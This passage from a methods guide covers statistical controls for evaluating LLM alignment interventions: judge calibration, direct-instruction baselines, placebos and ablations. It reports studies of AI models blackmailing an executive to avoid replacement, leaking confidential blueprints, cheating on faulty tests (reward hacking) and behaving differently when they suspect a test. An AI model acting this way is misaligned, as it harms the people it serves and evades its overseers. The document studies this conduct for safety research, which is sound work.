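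Calibrating the judge in every arm corrects for any remaining bias. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can depend on the records of behaviour it reads, so a team cannot in general reuse one agent's rates for another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) reports that when one judge graded answers to biology questions with known answers, its $J$ was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for Gemma 3.

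| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| True answers | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, one calibration for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

The shared calibration increased the error because dividing by a small $J$ magnifies any mismatch. PPI++ got the direction right, but even its interval excluded the true lead. Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model and the difference between them, with intervals, but this check can be falsely reassuring. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in $J$ included zero, yet the shared calibration still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were practically tied.

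Confirming that the judge's error rates match across arms takes many labels. Detecting a drop in specificity from 0.95 to 0.90 requires about 430 harmless labelled responses in each arm. The human audit by So covered 100 responses across three arms, which is enough to detect a very inaccurate judge but not a difference of that size. A team that applies PPI with labels from both arms need not show that the error rates are equal, because the interval accounts for the uncertainty about them.

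A panel of judges helps correct mistakes that only one of them makes. A study by So used three models from different companies and took the majority verdict. If three judges each erred independently on 10% of responses, the majority would err on only 2.8%. But language models share some biases, which voting cannot remove. In a test by Arawjo, a panel of six judges agreed substantially with human raters, but its scores showed a significant difference between groups of student essays that the human scores did not support.

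Many judges give a score instead of a verdict, and the researcher chooses the lowest score that counts as misbehaviour. A lower threshold catches more harmful responses but raises more false alarms. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four models on sound advice, such as keeping research data, and found that the models then gave bad advice about users' private data. With a threshold of 70 out of 100, misalignment rates on privacy questions rose from 0.2–2.4% before fine-tuning to 11.9–31.2% after it. The researchers repeated the analysis with thresholds from 50 to 90, and the rates changed but still rose after fine-tuning. A smaller gap, such as 8 points, might not persist across thresholds. The check also reuses the same scores, so it may not reveal whether the judge marks one arm's style too harshly at every threshold.

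### When people disagree

All these corrections assume that the human labels are correct. In So's audit of 100 responses, the two annotators, one with expertise in safety and compliance, gave the same label to 76. The panel of models agreed with one annotator on 76 responses and with the other on 90. The panel's estimated error rates therefore depend on which annotator's labels are treated as correct.

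Lee and colleagues assume that raters agree or that a fixed rule settles their disagreements. If neither is true, they suggest that the quantity to estimate may have to be a distribution of human judgments. Feng and colleagues single out safety alignment as a field where human labels are often noisy. A majority vote gives every response a label, but it treats a three-to-two split like a unanimous decision. Collecting more labels helps estimate more precisely what a particular group of raters thinks under particular instructions, but it cannot settle whether, for example, explaining how to pick a common lock counts as harm.

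The hypothetical team could calculate the gap separately from each rater's labels. If the principles do better by a similar margin for every rater, the disagreement hardly affects the comparison. If they do better under a strict reading of "harmful" but worse under a lenient one, the team has to publish both results and say which definition each one uses.

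## Comparing with no intervention and with a direct instruction

A misbehaviour rate is evidence for an intervention only when there is another rate to compare it with. In the invented study, the principles' rate of 12% is 18 percentage points below the rate for no prompt, but only 8 points below the rate for a one-line instruction. A team that published only the first comparison would leave out the easiest alternative for a developer to use.

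### What each baseline shows

Comparing an intervention with no intervention shows whether it changed anything, while comparing it with a direct instruction shows whether it achieves anything beyond what asking the model plainly would. The invented study allows both comparisons.

| Invented comparison | Difference | 95% interval | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles against no prompt | 18 points | 2 to 34 | Do the principles do anything? |
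| Instruction against no prompt | 10 points | −7 to 27 | Does asking plainly help? |
| Principles against instruction | 8 points | −6 to 22 | Do the principles do more than asking plainly? |

The one-sentence instruction achieves 10 of the 18 points of improvement, but that share is very uncertain. The data are compatible with the instruction having no effect and with it working as well as the principles.

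The interval for the difference between the principles and the instruction includes zero, so the results do not establish that the principles work better than the instruction, even though only the principles differ significantly from no prompt.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed prompting as a baseline for alignment research. Their models had not yet learned to follow instructions, so the prompt consisted of sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Today's models follow plain requests far better, so a direct instruction is now a harder baseline to beat.

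The no-intervention arm is still necessary because an instruction can make a model perform worse. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared activation steering with both an unmodified model and a prompted one. On 280 mathematics problems, prompting lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 81.4% to 79.3%, while the best steering method raised it to 84.3%. Steering therefore led prompting by 5 points, but 2 of those points arose because prompting lowered accuracy. With so few problems, all of these differences could be due to chance.

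Another of their tests shows how much the choice of baseline matters. The model reads a record of an agent's work and labels the agent's next action as safe or unsafe. The steered column below gives results for LAT, which finds a steering direction from the differences between pairs of activations. No other steering method did better on this test.

| Correct safety labels | Unmodified | Prompted | Steered (LAT) |
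|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37.2% | 46.9% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.7% | 51.1% | 46.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.8% | 48.9% | 51.1% |

Steering scores 11 to 17 points higher than the unmodified models. Compared with the prompted models, it is 1 point ahead on Qwen, 5 behind on Llama and 2 ahead on Gemma. If a paper reported only the first and last columns, steering would look like a large improvement on every model. There are only two labels, so always giving the more common one would be right at least half the time, and no arm does much better than that.

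### What makes the instruction a fair rival

A researcher who hopes a new method will win has little reason to work hard on the method it is compared with. Suppose the invented team took the principles through twenty drafts and wrote the instruction in a minute. Some of the 8-point gap may then come from the extra drafting, and a better instruction might have closed it. The team should write the same number of drafts for both prompts and test them on the same practice scenarios, separate from the 50 in the final test.

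The team also has to decide how much the instruction may reveal about the test. Any developer could write "Avoid causing harm." "Do not threaten to reveal an executive's affair" would probably work better, but only someone who had seen the scenario would think of it. A reasonable rule is that both prompts may use only what a developer would know before deployment.

Methods that learn from data have an advantage over a bare instruction, because the data contain information about the desired behaviour. If an intervention uses a hundred examples of good responses, the prompt it is compared with should be allowed to contain some of them. Otherwise the comparison can't separate the value of the method from the value of the examples.

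A prompt that makes the model reflect at length before answering gives it extra reasoning, which may help regardless of what the model reflects on. The instruction arm should be allowed the same amount of reasoning, or the team should report the length of each arm's responses. Both arms should also use the same items, sampling settings and judge. The prompts should go in the same place, either the system prompt or the user message, because a model may give more weight to its developer's instructions than to a user's.

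An intervention that performs only as well as a direct instruction can still be useful, because users can sometimes talk a model out of its instructions, and a change to its weights or activations may be harder to undo. To show that it is harder to undo, the team has to attack the instructed model and the modified model in the same way.

### Steering against prompting

The best-known dispute over this baseline began in January 2025 with *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Each method had to make a model include the concept in its answers to ordinary requests. The study used Google's Gemma-2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters and steered each at two layers.

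For the prompting arm, another language model wrote a prompt for each concept. The methods that learned from data could use 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. Steering also requires choosing a strength, since too little has no effect and too much garbles the text. Wu and colleagues drew ten requests per concept, tried 14 strengths on five of them, and tested the best strength on the other five.

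A language model then judged each answer on how well it included the concept ($c$), how well it addressed the request ($r$) and how fluent it was ($f$), with 0, 1 or 2 for each. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f},$$

which counts as zero if any part is zero. An answer with two 2s and a 1 scores 1.5, while a fluent and relevant answer that leaves out the concept scores nothing.

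| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Average over all four settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (a light form of fine-tuning) | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 (the paper's own steering method) | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means (simple steering) | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.165 |

Prompting scored much higher than the other methods on the larger model, although nobody had tuned the prompts. On the smaller model, it scored about the same as LoReFT. The paper's main table has no row for an unmodified model, so readers cannot tell whether the lowest scores, such as one steering method's average of 0.026, are better than doing nothing.

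The sparse autoencoder's low score drew the most attention. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. A researcher can then steer the model by turning one feature up. AxBench took its concepts from automatically generated labels for such features, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of these labels partly explains the low score.

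Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, made better labels by looking for features that became active on posts that users had tagged with a particular topic, such as baseball. The posts came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They discarded features that seemed to have little power to steer, kept the 50 best matches, and tried 20 strengths for each. Steering with these features came close to AxBench's score for LoRA fine-tuning on several of the sites, but it still fell short of prompting.

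The comparison with LoRA is weak because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench, which used different concepts. They reran prompting, but not LoRA, on their own concepts, and its scores also rose, possibly because the model understood the simpler labels better. LoRA might have improved for the same reason. Jørgensen and Hansen also describe AxBench as using one steering strength for every feature, whereas Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for each concept.

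Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers train models to follow instructions. This objection has some merit if the aim is to learn how a model represents concepts, since a feature can be informative without being the best way to control the model. It is much weaker for a developer choosing a method, who already has a model that follows instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen accept that prompting's lead matters for most practical uses.

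*Steer Like the LLM* responds differently, by training steering to reproduce the changes that a prompt makes to a model's activations. The best of eight variants scored 0.871 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.120 on the larger one, ahead of prompting on both. However, the prompting scores came from AxBench, whose 2025 prompts were machine-written and untuned, whereas the new method was trained on 72 examples per concept.

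The lead on the smaller model also came with a noticeable drop in how well the answers addressed the request. On the larger model, the lead was only 0.045 on a two-point scale. With 500 concepts, that gap is significant only if the concept-by-concept differences have a standard deviation below about 0.5, and the paper's main results don't report this standard deviation.

In a test of formatting instructions, such as answering in a set number of sections, prompting beat every steering variant on two of the four models and lost to the best variant on the other two. Combining prompting and steering often worked better than either alone. On Phi-3, adding steering to the prompt raised accuracy from 72.5% to 89.8% but made the answers slightly less coherent. To test whether an intervention adds something to an instruction, researchers can therefore include a fourth arm that has both. In the invented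 study, that arm would receive the one-line instruction followed by the principles.

Each side of this dispute could fairly object that its method was under-tuned when it lost. Poor labels held back the sparse autoencoders in 2025, and in 2026 a new steering method beat prompts that nobody had tried to improve. A baseline's published score also depends on the test items, as the rise in Jørgensen and Hansen's prompting scores shows. Anyone who proposes a new method should rerun the baseline on the new items and put as much effort into improving it as into the new method.

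More recent results vary widely by task. Cai and colleagues tested five simple rules, such as writing in lowercase or ending with a fixed sentence. Models told the rule in words followed it 90% to 96% of the time, compared with 28% to 39% under the best steering method for each model. No steering method produced the fixed sentence. In conversations that required several uses of software tools, the best steering method beat prompting on all three models, but by at most 2.3 points. Even the largest lead could be due to chance, particularly because the steering method was chosen as the best of several.

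### Telling a model not to blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic published an experiment by Lynch and colleagues that measured the effect of a direct instruction on serious misbehaviour. Claude Opus 4 played an email assistant in a fictional company, with the goal of serving American interests. The company emails it read showed that an executive was about to replace it with a model that had different goals, and that the same executive was having an affair. Claude resorted to blackmail in 96 of 100 runs.

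The researchers then added three lines to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. One prohibited jeopardizing human safety, and another prohibited disclosing confidential information outside the company. The other, which was closest to the blackmail scenario, was "Do not spread non-business personal affairs or use them as leverage." The blackmail rate fell to 37%. In a second scenario, in which the model could leak military blueprints to a competitor, the same three lines lowered the leak rate from 96% to 75%.

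Both effects are far larger than the random variation in the model's answers. The usual 95% interval is about 49 to 69 points for the drop in blackmail and 12 to 30 points for the drop in leaking. But each interval accounts only for variation among answers to a single scenario. The 38-point gap between the two drops suggests that how much an instruction helps varies widely between situations, and two scenarios are too few to estimate the average effect.

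Anthropic presented the result as a warning that instructions do not reliably stop such behaviour, and the 37% blackmail rate supports that. The 59-point drop is just as important for comparing interventions. Suppose another team had tested a long statement of principles in the same scenario, found a rate of 37%, and compared it only with the original prompt. The statement would have seemed very effective, although it did no better than a direct instruction of three short lines.

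Changing the model's goal had an equally large effect in another version of the leaking scenario, which contained no threat of replacement. Claude Opus 4 leaked the documents in 57% of runs when its goal was to serve American interests and in 2% when its goal was to let ethical principles guide all decisions. This change replaced the original goal instead of adding an instruction, so its effect is not directly comparable with the previous result. Still, it shows how much a one-sentence change can achieve without a more elaborate intervention.

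The direct instruction may have lowered the blackmail rate for reasons other than the model obeying it. The researchers had repeatedly revised the scenarios to make Claude models misbehave, so any later change to the prompt might lower the rate, whatever the change says. The instruction may also have made the model suspect a test. In a separate experiment with 500 runs, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment, without telling it how to behave. The published percentages put the overall blackmail rate between 16% and 30%, lower than with the direct instruction. Ruling out such explanations requires a placebo control, a prompt of similar form without the content thought to work.

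Independent tests in 2026 ran Anthropic's published code on other models, again with 100 runs per condition. The effect of safety instructions varied widely between models. The instructions lowered GPT-4.1's blackmail rate from 91% to 9% and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 95% to 10%, but the rate for DeepSeek Chat, an older model, was 72% without them and 74% with them. The effect also depended on the behaviour. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the instructions reduced document leaking from 54% to 12% but blackmail only from 99% to 64%.

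A team therefore can't use Anthropic's 37% as the direct-instruction baseline for another model, and has to run that arm itself. For some models, the scenario also can't show a difference between the arms. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which recognised the scenario as a test, and GPT-5.5 never blackmailed anyone, with or without safety instructions.

### Reflective prompts without a plain rival

Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, also known as *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence*, that ideas from Buddhism could make AI systems safer. In a pilot experiment, they tested GPT-4o on 100 potentially harmful requests from AILuminate, a public AI safety benchmark. One arm used the requests unchanged. Five arms added a prompt based on a single idea, such as mindfulness or care for all beings, and a seventh combined the ideas. GPT-4o also scored the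 responses from 0 to 100.

| Prompt | Mean score | Standard deviation | Gain over unchanged requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unchanged requests) | 59.4 | 17.0 | |
| Emptiness (holding beliefs lightly) | 64.7 | 14.5 | 5.2 |
| Prior relaxation (questioning assumptions) | 68.9 | 15.3 | 9.4 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 | 14.8 | 10.0 |
| Non-duality (no firm line between self and others) | 71.3 | 15.7 | 11.8 |
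| Boundless care | 71.6 | 14.6 | 12.2 |
| All combined | 74.7 | 14.9 | 15.3 |

An analysis of variance, which tests whether several averages differ by more than chance would allow, gave a clearly significant result ($F$ = 11.0, $p$ < 0.0001). Laukkonen and colleagues then used Tukey's test, which compares every pair of arms while limiting the risk of a false alarm across all the pairs. Every prompt except emptiness beat the unchanged requests significantly. For the combined prompt they report an effect size, Cohen's $d$, of 0.96. Cohen's $d$ is the difference in means divided by the typical standard deviation within an arm:

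$$d = \frac{74.7 - 59.4}{\sqrt{(17.0^2 + 14.9^2)/2}} \approx 0.96.$$

By convention, anything above 0.8 is a large effect.

Chance is not a plausible explanation for the 15-point gain, even though both tests ignore the pairing between arms that answered the same requests. The ranking among the contemplative prompts is less certain. Given the reported standard deviations, two arms had to differ by about 6.4 points to be significantly different under Tukey's test. The combined prompt led four of the other five by less than that, so the results only weakly support the paper's suggestion that combining the ideas works particularly well.

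The larger problem is that none of the seven arms was a plain safety instruction, so the experiment shows that contemplative prompts beat no prompt but not that they beat asking the model to be safe. The last lines of the combined prompt even tell the model to be "careful about potential harms". The prior-relaxation prompt also asks what harms could result from different responses, and it has the model write out its reflections in a separate step before answering. Some of the gains may therefore come from ordinary safety advice or extra reasoning.

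The scoring makes comparing with a direct instruction even more important. Only 20% of the score measured how harmful the response was. Another 40% measured depth of wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance, which the contemplative prompts explicitly instruct the model to show. If scores on those three criteria rose by 38 points on average and nothing else changed, the total would rise by the full 15 points without any response becoming less harmful. The judge's instructions also favoured depth and guidance over simple refusals, so a model that safely declined every dangerous request could lose marks for its tone.

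A fair baseline for this experiment would describe the judge's criteria in ordinary language, for example "Decline harmful requests clearly, show empathy, and suggest a constructive alternative." If the contemplative prompts scored higher than this baseline, that would be some evidence that the Buddhist ideas helped. The extra arm would have required 100 more responses and 100 more judgments. Even an unpaired comparison would have had 80% power to detect a difference of about 6 points.

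Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen tested the combined prompt again in *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (November 2026) and fixed several of these problems. They used it as a system prompt with eight models from six developers. They scored responses to 300 hazardous scientific requests only as safe or unsafe, using a published benchmark's judging prompt. They also sent most of the models 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process in Python, to check whether any gain in safety came merely from refusing more often.

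Without any prompt, three of the models responded safely to nearly all the hazardous requests. The other five did so between 36% and 72% of the time, which left room for improvement. The contemplative prompt sharply increased the share of safe responses and caused few extra refusals of harmless requests. A prompt that told the model it was a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes also sharply increased safe responses, but it made the model refuse many harmless requests.

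Lopez-Sola and colleagues combine the two results by averaging the share of hazardous requests that a model answers safely and the share of harmless requests that it does not fully refuse. A model that refused everything would score 100% on the first part and 0% on the second, or 50% overall. This is a sensible measure for any comparison with a direct instruction, because the easiest way to obey "avoid harm" is to refuse too much. Their chart of this measure covers only four models because it omits the three that were already safe and one that was not tested on harmless requests.

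The new study makes it much harder to dismiss the earlier gain as a product of a judge that rewards empathy, but it does not settle whether the contemplative content matters, because none of the other conditions plainly asks for safe behaviour. Those conditions were no system prompt, four short descriptions of an identity, and a long conversation between two copies of the model. Even telling the model that it was an ordinary tax accountant moderately raised the share of safe responses, so it is easy to do better than no prompt here. Lopez-Sola and colleagues see the contemplative prompt's results as the pattern one would hope for if a prompt changed how a model understands its situation. But a direct instruction such as "Refuse requests that could cause serious harm, and answer all others" might produce the same pattern. Testing it would take 550 responses per model.

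## Controls that show which part of an intervention works

An intervention may outperform a fair direct instruction because of something other than the component its designers credit. The invented principles differ from the one-line instruction in moral content, but they are also far longer, mention harm more often, and may make the model respond as if it were being tested. Any of these differences could explain part or all of the 8-point gap. A developer who knows which part works can keep it, drop the rest, and better predict whether the effect will hold in other settings.

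### What each control rules out

A placebo control copies an intervention's form without its key content. Here, it could be a 200-word statement about clear writing, with the same tone and position in the prompt as the invented principles. An opposite-content control uses the same kind of material with the reverse message, such as 200 words arguing that a model should put its assigned goal above people's welfare. Component removal leaves out one part of the intervention at a time.

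| Control | What stays the same | What changes | Result that counts against the claimed ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | Length, format, amount of training | The content, usually including the topic | The placebo works as well as the intervention |
| Opposite content | Length, format, amount of training, topic | The direction of the message | Both messages improve behaviour equally |
| Component removal | Everything except one part | That part | The effect survives without the part |

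Suppose the invented team adds the statement about clear writing as a placebo arm, and 9 of its 50 responses are harmful (18%). The improvement over no prompt then splits into two pieces:

$$\underbrace{30 - 12}_{\text{total: 18 points}} = \underbrace{(30 - 18)}_{\text{form: 12 points}} + \underbrace{(18 - 12)}_{\text{content: 6 points}}.$$

Only the 6-point difference is evidence for the principles themselves. Like the comparison with the instruction, it needs its own interval, which runs from about −8 to +20 points. An unpaired study would need about 550 scenarios per arm to detect a 6-point difference reliably.

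An opposite-content arm cannot replace the no-intervention arm, because the opposite content may itself increase misbehavior. If the model misbehaves in 12% of scenarios under the principles and 40% under their opposite, the 28-point gap may include both a benefit from the principles and harm from their opposite.

### Training on documents about AI

Language models are trained on a lot of text about AI, including stories in which it turns against people. Alignment midtraining is meant to counter this by training a model on documents about well-behaved AI before the final stages that turn it into an assistant. If the model's behavior improves, the cause could be the documents' message, the extra training, or exposure to the topic of AI safety.

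In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents. In one model's documents, AI systems took the aligned action, and in the other's, they took the misaligned action. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it chose the misaligned one.

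| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Because the two sets of documents were alike in number, style and subject, the 34-point gap between the two models on new scenarios is good evidence that the documents' message mattered. Extra training or greater familiarity with the topic should have helped both models.

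The comparison became less clear after Tice and colleagues trained all four models to act as assistants. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained earlier on documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on documents about *misaligned* AI now also did better than the ordinary-text model, though not as well as the aligned-AI model. Some of the 25-point benefit may therefore come from whatever the two sets of documents had in common. Each arm was also a single model, which took about 20,000 hours of processor time to train, and the published error bars cover variation across eight question formats but not between training runs.

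In March 2026, Korbak and colleagues tested the same documents on a larger scale in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* They made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. The first version was trained on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, the second on 230,000 about misaligned AI, and the third, the baseline, skipped this stage. All three then received the same reasoning training, with no safety training.

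On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the aligned documents gave the best results and the misaligned ones the worst, as expected. On seven chat tests, both kinds of document matched or beat the baseline. The gains were substantial on a test of concern for human well-being, where the *misaligned* documents did better, and on a blackmail scenario, where the aligned ones did. Without the misaligned arm, the chat results would have suggested that the aligned content worked. When the models acted as agents, the averages for the aligned, misaligned and baseline models did not differ significantly.

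Korbak and colleagues suggest that training on documents of either kind may make alignment more salient to a model, and might also make models better at recognising tests. Their design cannot rule out that extra training alone produced the gain, because the baseline did not receive the additional 340 million tokens (words or pieces of words). A fourth arm trained on unrelated documents would have shown how much of the gain came from extra training. All seven chat tests also used the same three models, so one unlucky training run could have made the baseline do worse on every test.

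In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues invented a world in which a model chooses a ship and crew for a trading voyage, so that the model's earlier training would not give away the answer. They trained one arm on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, and a control arm on the same amount of unrelated text. They then fine-tuned every model on example decisions.

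The control arm showed how much of the models' compliance came from midtraining. In one experiment, the fine-tuning examples illustrated five of the seven rules. Models followed those five fully whether they had been midtrained on documents about the charter or about unrelated subjects, so the examples alone were enough. For the other two rules, the charter documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model tested, and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Without the control, researchers might have attributed the whole 53% to the documents.

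Baines and colleagues then looked for the part of the documents that produced this gain. Many of the documents showed a dispatcher applying the rules to a particular case. For the two rules missing from fine-tuning, the researchers replaced these demonstrations with the same number of tokens describing the rules in general terms, so that the amount of training stayed the same. The gain shrank in both models, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to use descriptions to teach a model behaviour that nobody can demonstrate.

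Midtraining also had less effect when later examples contradicted it. When the charter and profit led to the same decision in all 8,192 fine-tuning examples, the charter-trained model followed the charter in 90% of later cases where the two conflicted. Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%. In the reverse experiment, the profit-trained model's rate of profitable choices fell from 92% to 46%, so the fragility is not specific to the charter. In conversation, the charter-trained model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so testing it only with questions about its values would have missed the change.

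A placebo has to match the intervention in every experiment that uses it as the comparison. When the researchers replaced supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards, the charter model's lead over the control fell from 34 points to 8. In that experiment the control had been trained on only 50 million tokens and the charter model on 190 million, so the extra training could account for part of even the 8-point lead.

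### One sentence in the team's instructions

Removing a component can show that the obvious interpretation of a result is wrong, as in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). AI agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 33% in the first round among teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, when that record was still empty.

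The team instructions included a sentence saying that code would be labelled as accepted if it passed the visible tests, so that sentence, rather than being in a team, might have encouraged cheating. Vaid gave the sentence to agents working alone and removed it for agents in teams. Together with earlier results from the same model, these tests cover agents working alone and in teams, each with and without the sentence.

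| Share of agents that cheated | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 4 of 60 (7%) | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| In a team, with an empty record | 4 of 68 (6%) | 133 of 408 (33%) |

The sentence raised cheating by 37 points among single agents and 27 points in teams. Teams cheated about as often as single agents without the sentence and somewhat less often with it. The smaller differences are uncertain because the four conditions come from three experiments with slightly different sets of problems. The 38-point gap between single agents with the sentence and team agents without it has an interval of roughly 25 to 51 points, which should be somewhat wider because the agents worked on at most 17 different problems.

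A teammate's cheating did affect other agents. When the record showed a teammate's cheat with the label "accepted", 81 of 84 agents cheated too. Removing only the labels lowered this to 74, and removing only the sentence about acceptance lowered it to 68. In a separate experiment that omitted both, 54 of 84 agents cheated, which suggests that removing either one alone understates the effect of official approval.

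Removing one component at a time can underestimate what each contributes, because the remaining components may have the same effect. If either a label or a sentence is enough to convey approval, removing just one changes little. Here the two single removals lowered the count by 7 and 13, and removing both lowered it by 27. That is 7 more than the sum of the single removals, a difference within the range of chance. It is safest to test the components separately and together, as in the two-by-two table.

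To explain why the 54 agents cheated without any sign of approval, Vaid suggests that the record also shows agents how to cheat, since it includes working code that passes the faulty test. A placebo for the social part of the record supports this. When single agents saw the cheat as an anonymous piece of code, cheating rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and attributing the same code to an accepted teammate did not raise it further.

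### Placebos for prompts, weights and length

When a model writes a program that fails, developers often show it the error and let it try again. The second attempt may succeed because the error was informative, or because the new prompt is laid out differently. İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, tested these explanations on small models, using 40 programming tasks that the models had found hard. Each experimental condition allowed four attempts per task, and a task counted as solved if any attempt passed the visible tests.

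The models solved 10 of the 40 tasks when the prompt included real information about the errors, and 12 with a placebo prompt that kept the task and layout but replaced that information with empty text. İşcan also trained a real adapter and a placebo adapter. The real adapter's 1,964 training examples paired a task and its failed program with the matching error, while the placebo's used the same errors shuffled among the tasks. The model solved 8 tasks with the real adapter, 10 with the placebo, and 8 with no adapter.

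Shuffling the explanations makes a good training placebo because it changes only which explanation goes with which problem, while the vocabulary, number of examples and training settings stay the same. An alignment team could fine-tune one model on scenarios paired with the right ethical reasoning and another on the same scenarios with the reasoning shuffled among them.

The study credited an intervention's content only if the arm beat the version without the intervention by a margin fixed in advance and also beat its placebo. An arm that passed only the first comparison would have shown an effect of form. Neither arm with real error information met both conditions, though 40 tasks are too few to show that the information is useless. The unpaired interval for the prompt comparison runs from 25 points worse than the placebo to 15 points better.

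A good placebo is hard to build, and one that makes the model worse will make the intervention look good. An early version of İşcan's placebo prompt left out the task as well as the error information, so almost any real prompt would have beaten it. The mistake showed up in a pilot run. Comparing the placebo with no intervention is a simple way to check for this problem.

Sometimes the main worry is length. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, studied why adding worked examples to a prompt helps some models and not others. The examples made prompts five to eight times longer, so Ovcharov replaced them with random text of the same length and measured how far the model's internal activations moved in each case. Depending on the model, random text alone produced between 11% and 79% of the movement. Subtracting it left the part due to content:

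$$\Delta_{\text{content}} = \text{shift}_{\text{examples}} - \text{shift}_{\text{random text}}.$$

Across ten models, larger content shifts went with larger gains in accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.65). Ovcharov presents this as a reversal of the usual view that larger shifts do harm. The published figures support the milder conclusion that the control strengthened an already positive relationship, since the rank correlation was about 0.42 before subtraction. The stronger correlation is also fragile with only ten models, and leaving one out lowers it to 0.50.

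Random text is a crude placebo because it differs from real examples in grammar and predictability as well as meaning, and a model may respond to its strangeness. Other studies have used more natural fillers. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) compared prompts that named specific persuasion strategies with longer, generic instructions to analyse persuasiveness. It used six wordings of the generic prompt so that the result was less likely to depend on one unlucky phrase. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaced a model's earlier replies in a conversation with a neutral text, repeated to match the length of each reply. Length was measured in words separated by spaces, so the number of tokens could still differ slightly.

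Controlling for prompt length can reduce an effect without eliminating it. *Rift* (2026) reports that a measure of a model's internal activity was 49% higher when the model was lying than when it was honest. The prompts that asked for lies were longer, so the researchers padded the honest ones with a repeated neutral word. The difference fell to 33%, so length accounted for about a third of the original difference. The lying prompts also asked the model to play a role, which the padding does not control for. Adding a condition in which the model plays an honest character would help to separate lying from role-play.

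### Suspicion of a test as a rival explanation

An intervention can lower the measured misbehaviour rate merely by making the model suspect it is being tested, and prompts can hint at this unintentionally. In *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, removing instructions to reflect on one's own thinking eliminated awareness of the test, even in capable models. Statements of principles often contain such instructions.

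Training can have a similar effect. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) discusses two models that differ only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. The model with more training mentioned being tested nearly twice as often. This is another reason a training intervention needs a placebo with the same amount of training.

The most direct way to measure the effect of a model's suspicion that it is being tested is to add an arm that tells the model it is in a test. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* did this with a blackmail scenario. The statement hardly changed the behaviour of Claude Opus 4, partly reduced blackmail by R1, and reduced blackmail by Claude Sonnet 4 as much as a warning that an audit was very likely. Because the effect varies between models, a team has to run this arm on every model it studies.

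Even this arm needs controls, as *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows. The study gave 35 models 200 harmful requests with different framings. The models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Telling them that a grader would assess the response lowered this to 13.2%, but telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%, so the first drop is not clear evidence that the models were reacting to being tested. Perhaps both statements made the models take the consequences more seriously. An academic framing left compliance at 18.1%, so extra words alone were not responsible. The study also ran harmless requests twice with identical text, and the results differed by only 0.14 points on average, so noise in the testing software cannot explain the drops.

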